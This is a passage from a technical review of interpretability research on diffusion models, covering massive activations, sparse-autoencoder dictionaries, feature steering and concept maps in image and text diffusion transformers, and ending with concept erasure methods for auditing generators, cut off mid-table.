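An edit also propagates differently in a transformer than in a U-Net. Adding a vector v to hₖ makes the final vector hₖ + v plus whatever the later blocks add. Those blocks receive the image only through the edited vectors, whereas a U-Net's skip connections carry an unedited copy around the middle block. The transformer's later blocks may still add something that cancels v.

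The unedited image can also influence the result through the prompt and the sampler. In SD3 and Flux, the prompt has its own vectors, which take in information from the image patches in earlier blocks and pass it back in later ones. The sampler carries most of the noisy image over to the next step, so an edit at a single early step changes only the small part that the denoiser contributes.

Some transformers use the U-Net's shape. In *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-Space Diffusion*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built EiT, which works directly on pixels, narrows its vectors towards the middle and widens them again. Long skip connections improved its FID from 3.50 to 3.10, but made almost no difference in JiT, a similar network of constant width (3.59 without them, 3.63 with them). EiT's narrow middle is a natural place to look for a compact representation of the image, but the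 skip connections can carry information past edits made there.

### A few channels with extreme values

*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured activations in SD3, SD3.5, Flux and DiT-XL. In each model, the same few channels, such as channel 810 in SD3, had far larger values than the rest at every patch. These "massive activations" coincide with peaks in the AdaLN scaling factors αₖ, so AdaLN probably controls which channels they occupy. Their size hardly varied across 1,000 prompts but grew as the noise fell, so they are smallest in the earliest denoising steps.

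To find out what the channels do, Gan and colleagues disrupted them in one layer and let the network finish its computation. Hair, eyes and textures lost detail, while the objects, colours and layout stayed the same. Disrupting the same number of randomly chosen ordinary channels had almost no visible effect. The altered images matched their prompts about as well as the originals, scoring higher in 46% of comparisons by one automatic measure and 51% by another.

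Gan and colleagues used this effect to improve image generation. At each step, they run the network normally and then repeat its later blocks with the massive activations suppressed, which gives an estimate that lacks detail. They then exaggerate the difference, as classifier-free guidance does with the prompt:

D(z, c) + w[D(z, c) − D(ẑ, c)]

Here z is the normal activation, ẑ is the suppressed one and w sets the strength. The fraction of each massive activation that ẑ keeps depends on the step:

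ρ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−12(t − 0.5)))

ẑ keeps 95% at t = 0.75 and 5% at t = 0.25, where t = 1 is pure noise. In SD3, these times correspond to σ = 3 and σ = 0.33, so the method barely affects the early steps.

Without classifier-free guidance, this raised SD3's score on HPSv2.1, an automatic measure of visual preference, from 21.8 to 28.7. Using random channels instead gave 23.4, and suppressing the massive channels by the same amount at every step gave 27.2. On DiT-XL, FID improved from 9.5 to 5.8, but recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images a model covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.55.

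Gan and colleagues don't suppress the massive channels in the early steps because they expect these channels to help form global structure. Their disruption test gives little support for this, since the layout stayed intact. The gain from the schedule shows only that suppression is more useful late than early.

The same channels distort comparisons between patches. Two patches with activations (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although they have nothing in common in the two ordinary channels. Gan and colleagues correct for this by passing the activations through the network's own AdaLN layer, which shrinks the large channels. They keep the spatial pattern of those channels as a separate, normalised map.

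| Task | Stable Diffusion features | Transformer, uncorrected | Transformer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts between photos (% correct) | 52.9 | 29.9 | 64.7 |
| Labelling image regions (mean IoU, %) | 54.8 | 48.8 | 54.9 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.256 | 0.220 |

The first column gives the best Stable Diffusion method in each comparison, counting only methods without task-specific training for matching. With uncorrected features, the transformer matches parts much worse than the U-Net. The correction more than doubles its score, so the uncorrected features already contained the information needed. An earlier transformer method, DiTF, had already reached 64.0% on this task, so most of the improvement isn't new. These tests also use real photographs, so they provide little evidence about the first steps of generation.

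### Dictionaries for transformer layers

Extreme channels can also make a sparse autoencoder look better than it is. Suppose a layer has two channels, one always equal to 100 and the other switching between −1 and +1. A dictionary that reproduces the constant channel and ignores the other has captured nothing that varies. But pooling both channels gives a variance of about 2,500 and a mean squared error of only 0.5, so the explained variance is 0.9998.

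Xu and colleagues appear to pool channels in this way. One of their dictionaries, for the third block of a PixArt-based model, explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features. Starting each dictionary's offset b at the average activation increased the share of features in use in every comparison. This would be expected if large constant values had been taking up capacity, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether massive activations were the cause.

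Huang and colleagues faced a related problem, because AdaLN changes the scale of activations from step to step. Their dictionary, TIDE, adapts with a step-dependent scale and shift, which start from the transformer's own AdaLN values. They trained it on activations from 80,000 existing captioned images with noise added, not from images being generated. On validation images, TIDE's mean squared error, averaged over the 28 layers, was 0.0102, compared with 0.0123 for a plain dictionary. On the training data, the errors were almost the same, 0.0031 and 0.0033.

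These dictionaries may not be very sparse. The largest has 73,728 features, so if the stated sparsity of 5% is the share active at each location, about 3,700 are active at once, compared with 10 to 160 in the SDXL Turbo dictionaries. TIDE's training loss also penalises differences between neighbouring steps, so any persistence of its features over time would partly reflect the training.

To find what the features represent, Huang and colleagues averaged activations over 1,000 images that shared an element, such as an eagle, and looked for the patches most similar to the average. The matching patches showed shadows, near and far regions, and parts such as an eagle's beak. This shows that the layer holds such information, but matching an average doesn't show that any single dictionary feature represents "beak". They present their edits, such as ageing a boy's face, as examples without scores.

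Huang and colleagues also observed that the dictionary's features change abruptly when an object's contours appear. Yeung and colleagues found a similar, single early change in Stable Diffusion's middle block, but the two changes may not coincide, because Huang and colleagues tie theirs to contours rather than to a noise level.

### Steering with one feature

Xu and colleagues provide the missing scores for edits. Their benchmark has 1,000 cases, each pairing one of 100 target descriptions, such as "red dress", with a source prompt. A segmentation model marks the dress in the original image, and D-Scope then chooses one feature by comparing the description with the image patches that activate each feature. At every denoising step t, it changes the activation at each marked patch to

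h + ρ · R(t) · u

where u is the feature's direction with length 1, R(t) is the typical length of an activation at that step, and ρ sets the strength. A positive score means that the marked region moved closer to the description, as judged by SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP.

A description names both an object and a property, so searching for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses. Subtracting the text vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" removes much of the object and leaves the colour. This contrastive search did better than the direct one with all 15 dictionaries in each of three models. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 1,000. The last column is for a dense direction based on the difference between activations for the original prompt and a prompt describing the edited image.

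| Model | Steps | Direct search | Contrastive search | Dense direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | One | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | One | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| SANA, the teacher of SANA-Sprint | Several | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 |

One feature thus achieved 69% to 82% of the dense direction's gain. However, Xu and colleagues report each case at the strength that gave the highest score, which inflates every method's result. The main comparison also lacks a random-direction baseline. Even a random direction could get a positive score if the best of several strengths is chosen, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from finding the right feature.

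The edits changed the image outside the marked region, even though the vector was added only inside it. In SANA-Sprint, the rest of the image changed by 0.15 to 0.18 on the LPIPS scale, about as much as with the dense direction (0.15). In the SANA teacher, the change was 0.23 to 0.25. Attention passes information between all patches, so an edit confined to some patches in one layer can affect the others in the next.

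The SANA teacher is the most relevant case for reuse across steps. Its dictionaries came from SANA-Sprint and were trained only on activations from a single run at the highest noise level. Their directions still worked when Xu and colleagues added them at every step of a longer generation, but the score doesn't separate the effect of the early steps from that of the late ones.

Massive activations might also skew the balance between steps. Suppose the ordinary channels always have a combined length of 10, and one massive channel grows from 0 to 100 during generation. R(t) would rise from 10 to about 100. With ρ = 0.15, the added vector would grow from length 1.5 to 15, so the same ρ would affect the ordinary channels ten times as strongly at the end as at the start. The real numbers are probably less extreme, but measuring R(t) without the massive channels would remove the doubt.

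### Concept maps from attention

A transformer's attention layers can be used to locate concepts without training a dictionary. In attention, each vector's output is a weighted average over other vectors, with larger weights for better matches. SD3 and Flux run image patches and prompt words through the same attention operation, so the word vectors also take in information from the image and change from layer to layer. In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, the prompt vectors stay fixed.

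Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, use this to map any word onto an image:

1. Turn each chosen word, such as "dragon" or "sky", into a vector with the model's text encoder.
2. In each layer, let these concept vectors read from the image patches and from one another, using the weights that the layer applies to the prompt. The patches don't read from the concept vectors, so the image stays the same.
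3. For each patch, take the inner product of its attention output with each concept's attention output, and convert these scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. Average the maps over the layers that keep text and image in separate streams, of which Flux has 18.

The maps depend on which words the user lists. If a patch scores 2 for "dragon" and 1 for "sky", the share for "dragon" is 0.73. Adding a third word that scores 3 lowers that share to 0.24, although the patch has not changed.

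Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on 4,276 photographs from 445 categories. They report that ConceptAttention outlined the main object better than 11 other methods that need no training for the task. Among those 11, a method that reads cross-attention maps from the U-Net of Stable Diffusion XL reached a mean IoU of 64.6%, and the highest-scoring method, which uses a vision model trained without labels, reached 69.4%. Most of the photographs have one central object, so a fixed box in the middle of the image would probably score well too.

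The maps show that patch and word vectors share directions that a simple inner product can detect. They cover only the concepts someone chose to list, and because the concept vectors never affect the image, the maps don't show which directions the network uses. The photographs also have a layout from the start, unlike an image at the first step of generation.

### Three stages across layers and steps

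Ning and colleagues asked what the layers do as a group, without naming any features. For one image, a layer's activations form a table with a row for each patch. After subtracting the average row, they compute the table's singular values s₁, s₂, …, which measure the strength of its independent patterns. The spatial participation ratio is

SPR = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ², with pᵢ = sᵢ² / Σⱼ sⱼ²

If two patterns each carry half the energy, SPR is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If one carries 90% and the other 10%, SPR is about 1.2. The participation ratio that Kadkhodaie and colleagues applied to the U-Net counts active channels, whereas SPR counts patterns across locations.

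A high SPR can mean a rich description of the image or merely a lot of noise, since noise spreads energy over many patterns. Ning and colleagues therefore also measured the squared distance between activations when they changed only the noise (N) and when they changed only the image (S). The noise fraction is N/(N + S).

With these two measures, they describe three stages:

- **Denoising or local expansion, in the shallow layers.** At high noise, the noise fraction falls with depth. At low noise, it is low from the start, and SPR rises as the layers build up local features.
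- **Basis lift-up, in the deep layers.** SPR rises sharply while the noise fraction remains low.
- **Posterior projection, in the final linear layer.** SPR drops as the layer combines the patterns into an estimate of the clean image.

The absolute value function shows why expansion might help. A linear layer can't compute |y| from y alone. But if an earlier layer expands y into two numbers, ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), the linear layer can add them to get |y|.

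JiT and EiT follow this pattern, and so does SiT, a latent transformer that predicts a velocity containing noise. EiT reaches a noise fraction of 0.28 at block 7 of 24, and JiT reaches it at block 8 of 12. Ning and colleagues describe EiT as denoising earlier, which is true relative to depth, but the two networks take almost the same number of blocks to reach that level.

To test whether lift-up matters, Ning and colleagues trained a version of JiT with a penalty on any layer whose SPR exceeded 16. FID worsened from 3.59 to 3.79. The penalty may also have constrained shallow layers, where noise can raise SPR, so the loss in quality may not come from the deep layers alone. The length of the lift-up stage predicts quality only among networks of similar size. The smallest EiT and the largest JiT both have six lift-up layers, but their FID scores are 3.10 and 1.85. Ning and colleagues say it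 is still unclear whether a long lift-up stage is necessary.

The noise fraction needs careful interpretation in the earliest steps, where some dependence on noise is unavoidable. For a single component of the image with variance v, the noisy input has a noise fraction of σ²/(σ² + v), and multiplying the component by a constant doesn't change that. A linear denoiser can lower the overall fraction only by suppressing the noisier components. At σ = 9, the top of the range over which Ning and colleagues average, even a component with variance 100 has a noise fraction of 0.45. Dependence on noise is also useful at this stage, because with a deterministic sampler the starting noise determines the image's layout.

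### Comparison with the U-Net results

Switching off one block at a time in SDXL Turbo revealed separate blocks for composition and for colour and texture. None of the transformer studies above runs that test across all layers, so it is unclear whether transformers divide the work as sharply. The evidence points to intermediate layers, though the range differs between models. Ning and colleagues could recover the clean image with a linear probe from the first lift-up layers onwards. Gan and colleagues got the best results in SD3 by intervening between blocks 4 and 10, and chose block 20 for SD3.5 and block 22 for Flux. Their intervention targets fine detail, so the best layer for moving an object could be different.

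Step dependence is easier to see in transformers because AdaLN directly scales each channel according to the denoising step. Much of it may be a change in scale without a change in meaning, which would explain why dictionaries from a one-step model still work in a longer run. Yeung and colleagues' results for DiT-XL/2 don't settle whether content also changes faster in transformers.

Whether researchers can steer a transformer's early denoising steps is still largely unknown. Xu and colleagues edited attributes such as colour and material inside a fixed region, but at every step. Gan and colleagues worked mainly on the late steps, and Huang and colleagues show only examples. None of them tried to move an object during the early steps alone, as Tinaz and colleagues did in Stable Diffusion.

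Tinaz and colleagues expected transformers to contain concepts similar to those they found in the U-Net. The results from PixArt and SANA broadly support this, since individual features in those models respond to recognisable things and can change them. They don't test the more specific claim about timing, that a layout readable from the first step gives way to style and then to detail.

The U-Net's skip connections may explain why Tinaz and colleagues could not move objects in the middle stage of generation. Repeating the experiment on a transformer without long skips, and applying the edit to both guidance runs, would largely remove that explanation. If objects still moved only when σ was above about 2.3, the limit would come from the denoising process rather than the U-Net.

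## Denoisers for text and other data

Diffusion transformers can also generate text. A diffusion language model starts from a row of hidden tokens (words or parts of words) and fills them in over several steps, whereas most other language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token after another from left to right. Among diffusion language models, researchers have most closely examined LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, and Dream, with 7 billion. Their layers resemble those of an image transformer, but their noise hides tokens instead of adding random values, which changes what an early step can contain.

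### Noise that hides words

To make a training example, the training program takes a text and replaces each token with a special mask token with probability s. At s = 0 the text is intact, and at s = 1 every position is masked. The network reads the result and outputs, for each position, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training minimises

(1/s) · Σ −log p(correct token)

where the sum runs over the masked positions. The factor 1/s balances the mask rates. In a text of 100 tokens, s = 0.9 masks about 90 positions and s = 0.1 masks about 10, and dividing by s gives both cases the same total weight of 100.

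Masked diffusion models for text hide some tokens completely and leave the rest intact, whereas Gaussian diffusion adds noise to every pixel. The network can see which positions are masked, and the fraction of masked positions takes the place of the noise level σ. An image denoiser's best estimate for a pixel that could be black or white is grey, but no word lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a text denoiser gives each word a probability. These probabilities can be read directly from the output, so an internal feature for sport is informative only if it reveals more than the probabilities of words such as "goal" and "match" already do.

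Suppose a two-token text is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". With both positions masked, the network gives each possible token at each position a 50% probability. Filling both positions at once would produce a mismatch, such as "New Angeles", half the time. Filling in the first and running the network again avoids this, so the sampler reveals only some of the tokens at each step.

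An image sampler starts from different noise in each run, and if the sampler is deterministic, that noise and the prompt fix the layout. A diffusion language model instead starts every run from the same row of masks, so its first-step activations for a given prompt and length are always the same. A probe on those activations could predict which texts the prompt makes likely, but not which one a particular run will produce. That depends on the tokens the sampler draws, so a text version of the layout test would have to begin after the first few tokens are visible.

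### When the subject of a text settles

In text, an early step is one where most positions are still masked. Text has no exact counterpart to layout, but its length, its subject and the points where its parts end all constrain many positions at once. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) measured when a text's subject, sentiment and style settle.

They trained TopK dictionaries on Dream, LLaDA and two smaller models, MDLM and SEDD, which have 124 million weights each. They picked the features that best separated sports from business news, positive from negative film reviews, and formal from informal writing. They then generated new texts, recorded these features at every step, divided each run into eight equal blocks and computed the share of the features' total growth in each block. For example, if a feature's activation starts at 0, is 5, 6, 8 and 8 after the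 first four blocks, and then stays at 8, the shares for those four blocks are 62.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 0%.

In MDLM, the topic features reached half of their growth by step 22 of 1,024, and the sentiment features by step 232. The first of eight equal blocks of steps accounted for 71% of the topic growth. If the features followed the number of visible words, and words appeared at an even rate, each block would account for 12.5%. This order looks similar to the image result, where the arrangement settles before the style.

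The larger models don't follow the same order. In LLaDA, about 72% of the sentiment growth occurred in the first block, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, none of the three grew during the first six blocks. Zhou and colleagues think this is because Dream started from the weights of an autoregressive model. So topic doesn't always settle first, even though it constrains more words than anything else they measured.

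Growth in a feature also isn't the same as a decision. The features could rise early while the text can still change its subject, or the subject could be fixed before they rise. Zhou and colleagues tested the timing indirectly, by steering the text with a strength that followed each attribute's growth and comparing this with equal strength at every step. Their theory predicts the benefit. If an edit's effect is proportional to its strength and its cost to the square of its strength, and the cost is the same at every step, the best schedule beats the uniform one by a factor ρ, where

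ρ² = N · Σ sᵢ² / (Σ sᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the effect of a unit edit in block i and N is the number of blocks. If the effect is the same in every block, ρ is 1. If the first of eight blocks has 71% of the total effect and the rest is spread evenly over the other seven, ρ is about 2.

In MDLM, both schedules raised the target attribute from 34% to about 89% on an automatic classifier. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 46 to 60 with the adaptive schedule and to 86 with the uniform one. Across all four models, the adaptive schedule gave better text in 82% of comparisons at equal control, but more control in only 47% at equal text quality, perhaps because control had already levelled off. At equal peak strength, it gave equal or better text in 97.5%, but this is nearly guaranteed because it changes the activations less in total. The adaptive schedule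 helped least in Dream, where all attributes form in the same short window.

### Dictionaries for masked and visible positions

A masked position holds no word, so its activations must come from the surrounding text. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two kinds of dictionary for Dream and LLaDA, one on activations at masked positions and one on activations at visible positions. For comparison, they trained dictionaries on two autoregressive models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B for Dream and LLaMA-3-8B for LLaDA. They trained 36 dictionaries per model, covering six layers and six levels of sparsity. Each dictionary has about 16,000 features and was trained on 150 million tokens from the same collection of text.

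A second language model, GPT-4o mini, described each feature from its strongest examples, then used the description to predict which unmarked passages would activate the feature. Its predictions were correct for 100% of the passages for a feature that responds to the letters "ht" and 93% for one that responds to mentions of the Internet of Things. Another feature seemed to respond to the letter "e". The model predicted that this feature would be active in all 14 passages, but it was active in only four.

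Surprisingly, replacing activations in the early layers of Dream and LLaDA with reconstructions from very sparse dictionaries lowered the networks' loss. In autoregressive models, this replacement nearly always raises the loss, because the reconstruction loses information.

A perfect dictionary would leave the loss unchanged, so any improvement comes from the dictionary's errors and doesn't show that it captured the layer unusually well. In LLaDA, the change in loss generally shrank towards zero as Wang and colleagues allowed more active features. Early activations may contain variation that later layers handle badly and that a crude reconstruction removes. Replacing the activations with their average, or adding random errors of the same size, would show whether the learned features matter, but Wang and colleagues don't report either control.

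Their explained variance can also make a dictionary look better than it is. They divide the error by the average squared size of the activations without first subtracting the mean, so large constant values can raise the score, as with the extreme channels of image transformers.

### Steering at every step

Researchers steer an autoregressive model by adding a feature's direction as the model generates text from left to right. In a diffusion language model they can add it at every denoising step, because each position passes through the network many times. Wang and colleagues generated 30 tokens in 30 steps. They steered all positions in Dream but only the masked ones in LLaDA.

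They scored each feature by how much more the text expressed the feature's concept (C) and by the relative drop in perplexity (P), combined as

S = C + 0.3 · P

P is negative when steering makes the text less fluent. The table gives S for Qwen and for Dream's two kinds of dictionary.

| Layer | Qwen | Dream, masked positions | Dream, visible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
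| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Wang and colleagues say diffusion models typically score 2 to 10 times higher in deep layers, but Dream's results don't support this. Its best score is 1.6 times Qwen's at layer 23, and Qwen scores higher at layer 14. At layer 27 Qwen's score is negative, so a ratio there isn't meaningful. LLaDA fits the claim at its second-deepest layer, where it scores 0.20 against LLaMA's 0.04, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because the penalty for lost fluency pushes LLaMA's total close to zero. LLaDA's concept gain at that layer is 0.25 against LLaMA's 0.17, or about 1.5 times as much.

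The comparison is fair in some respects. The models are similar in size, their dictionaries have the same design and training text, and the steering tests used the same range of strengths and the same output length. Dream was also initialized from autoregressive weights, so an autoregressive model is a sensible baseline. But the interventions differ in size. If the edit to Qwen touches each of 30 generated tokens once, it amounts to 30 additions. The edit to Dream touches 30 positions at each of 30 steps, for 900 additions. Each model also used features from its own dictionary, so the test compares different concepts as well as different models.

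The fluency term is also hard to interpret because it relies on perplexity, which can be low for bad text. Zhou and colleagues found that strong steering made LLaDA repeat itself, which lowers perplexity, so for that model they had a language model judge fluency instead. The same problem could explain why steering Dream at layer 27 with the visible-position dictionary lowered perplexity by 18%. Dream still leads at that layer without the fluency term, with a concept gain of 0.33 against 0.03 for the baseline, Qwen. However, Qwen's gain was 0.28 only four layers earlier, and that collapse accounts for most of the gap.

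Wang and colleagues compared dictionaries only with other dictionaries. Zhou and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which steers with the difference between average activations for two kinds of text. On Dream, it reached 95.5% control with a perplexity of 12, while dictionary features at uniform strength reached 99.5% with a perplexity of 36. On LLaDA, the simpler method reached only 53% control, against 95% for the dictionary, so the benefit of using a dictionary depends on the model.

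### Decoding orders and instruction tuning

A diffusion language model can fill in positions in any order. Wang and colleagues tested Dream on 800 school mathematics problems and had it reveal one token at each of 128 steps. Dream solved 8% of the problems when it filled positions in random order. It solved 56% and 59% with two orders that start with the positions where the network is most confident.

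They used Jaccard overlap to compare the leading features at each masked position with those at the previous step. With the random order, the features changed little. With the confident orders, the features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled, and features in deep layers kept changing even after a position's token was fixed. Image denoisers also replace many of their leading features during a run, but that comparison was with the first step rather than the previous one.

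Wang and colleagues conjecture that these changes indicate good performance. Three decoding orders are too few to test this, and two of them are closely related. The random order may also produce such poor partial answers that the network has little to update. They report in an appendix that the strongest feature at a position stayed largely the same from step to step in all three orders, so the changes are mostly among the weaker features.

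They also tested whether a dictionary trained on Dream's base model still works on the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. At five of the six layers, the base dictionary changed the fine-tuned model's loss almost exactly as much as a dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model itself. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base dictionary raised the loss noticeably more, and the gap was larger on the model's own answers to instructions.

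One dictionary can serve several fine-tuned versions of a model, which is practical evidence of reuse. This doesn't show that separately trained networks learn the same features, since the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the base model. The test measures loss, which could stay the same even if some features had changed their meaning.

### An internal measure of progress

Many image denoisers receive the noise level as an input. Dream and LLaDA receive no such number, although the fraction of visible tokens plays the same role. Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, asked whether the networks work it out for themselves. They defined progress as

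τ = 1 − (number of masked positions) / L

where L is the length of the answer. τ runs from 0, when everything is masked, to 1, when the answer is complete.

They first trained a probe, a small neural network, for each layer of Dream and of LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA. Each probe predicted τ for the whole text from the activation at one position. In LLaDA, the probes explained more than half of the variance at every layer. If τ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, explaining half the variance means a typical error of about 0.2, so a single position gives a rough idea of how far along the whole text is. The probes did slightly better at masked positions than at visible ones. Linear probes also worked in the early and middle layers but failed in the last ones, where the information is apparently still present but not in linear form.

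To test whether the networks use this information, Rulli and colleagues averaged the activations in each layer separately for 100 stages of progress. During generation, they subtracted the average for the current stage t and added the average for another stage t′:

h − μ(t) + μ(t′)

Shifting layer 29 of LLaDA or layer 25 of Dream towards a later stage made the networks more confident in their predictions, while shifting it towards an earlier stage made them less confident. Random changes of the same size produced no consistent trend and altered the predictions about half as much.

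Shifts in shallow layers had no more effect than random ones. After the researchers shifted layer 6 of LLaDA, probes on later layers mostly read the original value again. This correction was weakest in the early denoising steps, where a shift to the final stage persisted almost to the last layer. The network therefore seems to recompute its estimate of progress repeatedly, which would make that estimate hard to change with a single edit.

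In most layers, one direction accounted for over 90% of the variation in the averages, and shifting along only the two main directions reproduced the effect of the full shift. This could be partly because the averages pooled masked and visible positions. Suppose every masked position has activation (0, 1) and every visible one has (1, 0). With a quarter of the text visible, the average is (0.25, 0.75), and with three quarters visible it is (0.75, 0.25). The average moves along a straight line even though neither kind of activation has changed. Adding the difference between these two averages to the activations would make masked positions look more like visible ones.

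Such a mixture can't explain everything, because it would produce a straight line, whereas the measured averages follow a curve. The probes also detected progress from masked positions alone. Computing the averages from only masked positions would remove the doubt about the steering result.

The signal may also reflect confidence more than time. Confidence and time usually rise together, because a network that sees more of a text can predict the rest more reliably. Comparing an easy text and a hard text with the same fraction masked could separate them. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the signal is mixed up with which tokens are likely. Steering Dream towards the final stage cut its score on mathematics problems from 68.8% to 23.1%, mainly because it placed the end-of-text token too early, leaving everything after it empty. LLaDA's scores on the same problems stayed between 81.0% and 84.1%,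 compared with 84.3% without steering.

Dream's failure also shows that an end token works like layout. If the model places one near the start of the answer while most positions are still masked, that token fixes the length of the text and leaves no room for the rest.

### Music, proteins, video and robots

For audio, the most detailed measurements come from text-to-music systems. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, searched three of them for the layers that control musical properties such as tempo, mood, instruments and the singer's gender. They generated music from a prompt for, say, a trumpet, but gave one cross-attention layer the prompt for a violin. The layer's impact is

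I = (one-layer score − trumpet score) / (violin score − trumpet score)

where each score measures how well the audio matches "violin". If the scores are 0.2 with the trumpet prompt everywhere, 0.6 with the violin prompt everywhere and 0.3 when only one layer gets the violin prompt, that layer's impact is 0.25.

In each model, only a few neighbouring layers had an average impact above 0.10: 7 of 64 in AudioLDM2, which is a U-Net, and 3 of 24 in Stable Audio Open and 2 of 24 in Ace-Step, which are transformers. The same layers affected most of the properties, whereas Staniszewski and colleagues note that studies of image generators found largely separate layers for different kinds of concept. The method replaces only what a layer receives from the prompt, so it locates where the prompt influences the network, which may not be where the network represents the music.

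They then steered Ace-Step by adding directions to the activations. Adding the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts worked better in the two chosen layers than in all 24. The score, which is higher when the concept is stronger for a given amount of change to the music, rose from 0.075 to 0.104. Directions from a sparse autoencoder in the same two layers scored 0.118, but the uncertainty on each score is about 0.02. In a listening test, 32 people rated how well each method added the concept without spoiling the music. The average difference got 3.32 out of 5 and the autoencoder 3.22. They computed separate directions for the other steering methods at every denoising step, so their main results don't show whether one direction works both early and late.

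Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed audio that a music generator works on. The features show how pitch, timbre and loudness develop during generation, but they describe the sound, not the denoiser's activations.

Two studies have examined activations in versions of RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins by removing noise from their structure. *FoldSAE* (2025) links features in RFdiffusion's activations to secondary structure, the local folding of the chain into helices and sheets, and to how much of the surface is exposed to water. Steering these features changes both properties in the generated protein. *VFUSE* (2026) examines a later version, RFdiffusion3, and reports that probes work better on a dictionary's features than on the raw activations of the network's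 twelfth block. The features are computed from those activations and can't contain more information, so the dictionary must have made existing information easier for a simple probe to use.

Comparable measurements inside video denoisers are hard to find, and it is unclear whether anyone has made them for small molecules. The growing literature on robot control mostly concerns the policy network as a whole. *SteerAct* (2026) and *RoboIRS* (2026) describe earlier work that found motion features in models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and used those features to change a robot's behaviour. *SteerAct* mentions steering that differs between denoising steps, but this doesn't establish what the early steps represent.

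### Noise, data and network

Every text starts from the same row of masks, so the first step contains no content specific to one text. Photographs have strong low frequencies, which survive Gaussian noise longest, so their broad structure is expected to appear before detail. Masking gives no reason to expect this order in text, because it removes a word's contribution to the subject and its exact spelling together. A text's subject can still settle quickly, because a few visible words reveal it. If MDLM unmasks about one token per step, about 20 words were enough for half of the growth in its topic features.

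Whether a denoiser tracks the corruption level doesn't seem to depend on the type of noise. The ImageNet denoiser of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, which also isn't given the noise level, produced longer codes for noisier images. Both kinds of network need an estimate of how reliable their input is, so this similarity may come from the task.

Dream and LLaDA use the same kind of noise and the same training loss, yet their features grow at different times. The noise therefore can't explain the difference, and Dream's autoregressive initialization is a plausible cause. MDLM and SEDD share an architecture and training data but use different losses, and in both, topic features grow mainly in the first block. However, their features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, compared with 0.23 for MDLM and the much larger Dream, which have related losses. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the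 training objective shapes the features more than the architecture does. These scores are low, and two dictionaries trained on the same language model can also disagree about many features, so the natural baseline is the similarity between two dictionaries trained on MDLM.

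## Using the features to inspect and audit a generative model

A company that releases an image generator may want to know whether the model can still produce nude pictures, draws mostly women when the prompt mentions a nurse, or copies photographs from its training data. An audit answers such questions with a procedure that has known rates of missed cases and false alarms. Finding a feature labeled "nudity" is not enough for an audit, because the label can be wrong and doesn't come with either rate.

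Researchers could use internal features to detect a certain kind of content from a model's activations, trace an output to the features that caused it, or change features so that the model stops producing the content. The last task, called concept erasure, has the best measurements because anyone can generate images before and after the change and compare how often the content appears.

### Choosing which features to remove

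In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) removed objects, such as cats, and painting styles from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model came from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 styles, whose developers had fine-tuned it on the benchmark's pictures. Cywiński and Deja trained one dictionary on the decoder block that most affected objects and another on the block that most affected style. Each dictionary has 20,480 features and covers all 50 denoising steps.

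1. Generate images with and without cats, and store the feature activations at every step.
2. For each feature i and each step, compute the average activation μᵢ over both sets of images. Divide it by the sum over all features, and subtract:

   score = μᵢ(cats) / Σⱼ μⱼ(cats) − μᵢ(others) / Σⱼ μⱼ(others)

3. Keep only the features with the very highest scores. This leaves one feature per step for a style and about two for an object.
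4. During generation, find the locations where a chosen feature is more active than its overall average. Replace its activation f there with γ·m·f, where m is the feature's average on cat images and γ is a negative number.
5. Turn the result back into an activation, and leave everything else in the block unchanged.

A feature that accounts for 2% of the activation on cat images and 0.1% on other images scores 0.019. If f and m are both 2 and γ is −15, step 4 changes the activation from 2 to −60. This does much more than switch the feature off, so it is limited as evidence in the same way as the strong edits to SDXL Turbo.

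The dictionary still leaves someone to decide how many features to change and how strongly. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, reduced this work by training the dictionary to give each concept a single feature. They start from an ordinary dictionary, assign each concept its highest-scoring feature and continue training with an extra penalty:

−log s(v)

Here v is the raw score of the assigned feature on an image that contains the concept, and s maps v to a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.69 for v = 0 and 0.05 for v = 3, so training pushes the feature to respond strongly. Another penalty discourages object and style features from being active together. With one feature per concept, only the strength needs tuning, which takes 7 trial runs per concept. SAeUron needs 210 (7 strengths times 30 possible numbers of features).

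### What the benchmark measures

UnlearnCanvas uses trained classifiers to evaluate the images. The table gives results averaged over the 20 objects. SalUn, the strongest competitor, fine-tunes the model's weights instead of editing activations.

| Method | Removed object not recognised (%) | Other objects recognised (%) | Styles recognised (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
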